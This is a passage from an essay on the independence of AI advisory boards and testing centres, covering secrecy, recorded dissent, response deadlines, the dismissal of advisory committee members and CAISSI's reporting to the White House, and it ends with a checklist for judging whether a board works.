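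The EU regulation does not require the panel to meet in public. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, unless this would reveal business secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests. Alerts are not on the list of documents to publish. An alert might count as an opinion, but the exception for business secrets could easily cover it, so the public may not find out when the panel sends one.

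Opening every meeting to the public could make board members less candid. In 1993, members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that the public would eventually be able to read transcripts of their discussions. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage compared transcripts from before and after, and found that members had become less willing to voice disagreement. Companies would also refuse to discuss unreleased models in public. A sensible compromise is to hear confidential evidence in private, debate the recommendations in public and publish how each member voted.

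Recorded dissent is especially useful on a board with both executives and technical experts, because it shows whether the two groups disagreed. Feynman, for example, threatened to take his name off the Rogers Commission's report unless the commission included his appendix on the space shuttle. Without the appendix, readers would have known much less about how much NASA's engineers and managers disagreed about the risk. A less famous member might have backed down. A board can make dissent easier by giving every member the right to attach a signed statement to a report.

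The EU regulation does not require the panel to publish vote counts or minority views. If 29 members wanted to warn the AI Office about a model and 31 did not, the public might never know that the panel was divided.

A duty to reply makes it harder for a government to ignore its advisers quietly. Under the US statute on advisory committees, the president has a year after a presidential committee publishes a report to tell Congress what he proposes to do about its recommendations, or why he will do nothing. If PCAST published its report on AI risk on 12 February 2027, the president could wait until February 2028 to respond. By then developers would probably have replaced every model the council considered. The secretary of transportation has 90 days to answer a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, and must give reasons for any refusal. An AI board could reasonably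 ask for the same deadline, or a shorter one for an urgent warning.

### Dismissal and cancellation

Members who expect to lose their seats for giving unwelcome advice may soften it. On 20 January 2025 the acting secretary of homeland security, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed everyone on the department's advisory committees, citing the misuse of resources. The AI board had already published its framework, but the dismissals cut short the Cyber Safety Review Board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies.

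Neither the executives nor the independent experts on those boards had any protection. Requiring a committee by law may not protect its members either. Congress had required the department to have an advisory committee on aviation security, and after 20 January that committee still existed but had no members. A law that protects a board should therefore also set fixed terms, limit the grounds for removing members and give the government a deadline for filling empty seats.

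Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine committee in June 2025, citing conflicts of interest, although declared conflicts had become rare. His department also gave a more political reason in its announcement, which was that the Trump administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority of the members until 2028. Kennedy named eight replacements two days later. In December the new committee voted to end the recommendation that every newborn get a hepatitis B vaccine.

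Conflict-of-interest rules can therefore give a government an excuse to remove advisers it does not want. It would be better to keep the rules intact and require an ethics official, rather than a minister, to make a separate finding about each member that names the interest. Kennedy could not easily have obtained 17 such findings at once. Informal assurances are a poor substitute. Senator Bill Cassidy had told the Senate in February that Kennedy, if confirmed, would maintain the committee "without changes".

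Members of the EU panel have stronger formal protection. They serve for two years, and the regulation allows the Commission to dismiss them for breaking the rules on independence or confidentiality. It does not list unwelcome opinions as grounds for dismissal. But the Commission could dismiss a member for breaching confidentiality if they revealed a danger that officials wanted to keep quiet. All 60 terms also end at the same time, in 2028, when the Commission could decline to renew the members it found difficult. Replacing a whole panel would take longer if the terms were staggered.

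A government can also avoid unwelcome advice by never appointing a board, and cancelling a planned board causes far less controversy than dismissing an existing one. Australia's government planned a permanent AI advisory body and chose 12 nominees, then dropped the plan. In November 2025 it announced an AI Safety Institute. An institute can run tests that a part-time board cannot, but its staff work for the government.

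### A testing centre that depends on the White House

The US testing centre, CAISSI, illustrates the risks of that dependence. Its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News that relied on two former officials who spoke anonymously. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that the government might alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

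The centre needs more money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April a new director lost the job within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. Congress was already asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, so the recent White House request is probably not the reason it stopped. Underfunded and without a permanent director, the centre may have been unable to resist pressure or to finish its work.

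The centre's silence matters to PCAST because a council of executives especially needs test results from people outside the companies. The council could ask for the centre's unpublished results and include them in its report. But the White House appoints the council and may now be directing the centre, so neither is well placed to reveal that the other has withheld something. An outside evaluator with its own donors, such as METR, would be more independent of the White House but would still need the companies' permission to access their models.

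### Signs of a working board

Outsiders can look for the following signs without seeing anything confidential. A board in its first year may not have had time to show all of them.

- The board publishes the dates and agendas of its meetings, and meets often enough to deal with its subject.
- It has asked a company for information the company had not offered, and its report records the answer.
- Its reports explain what members could not see, and what they saw but could not publish.
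- Readers can find out how members voted, who withdrew and why the minority disagreed.
- The board has examined at least one subject that the government did not assign.
- The government has replied in writing, by a deadline, to a recommendation it disliked.
- Members who gave unwelcome advice still have their seats.
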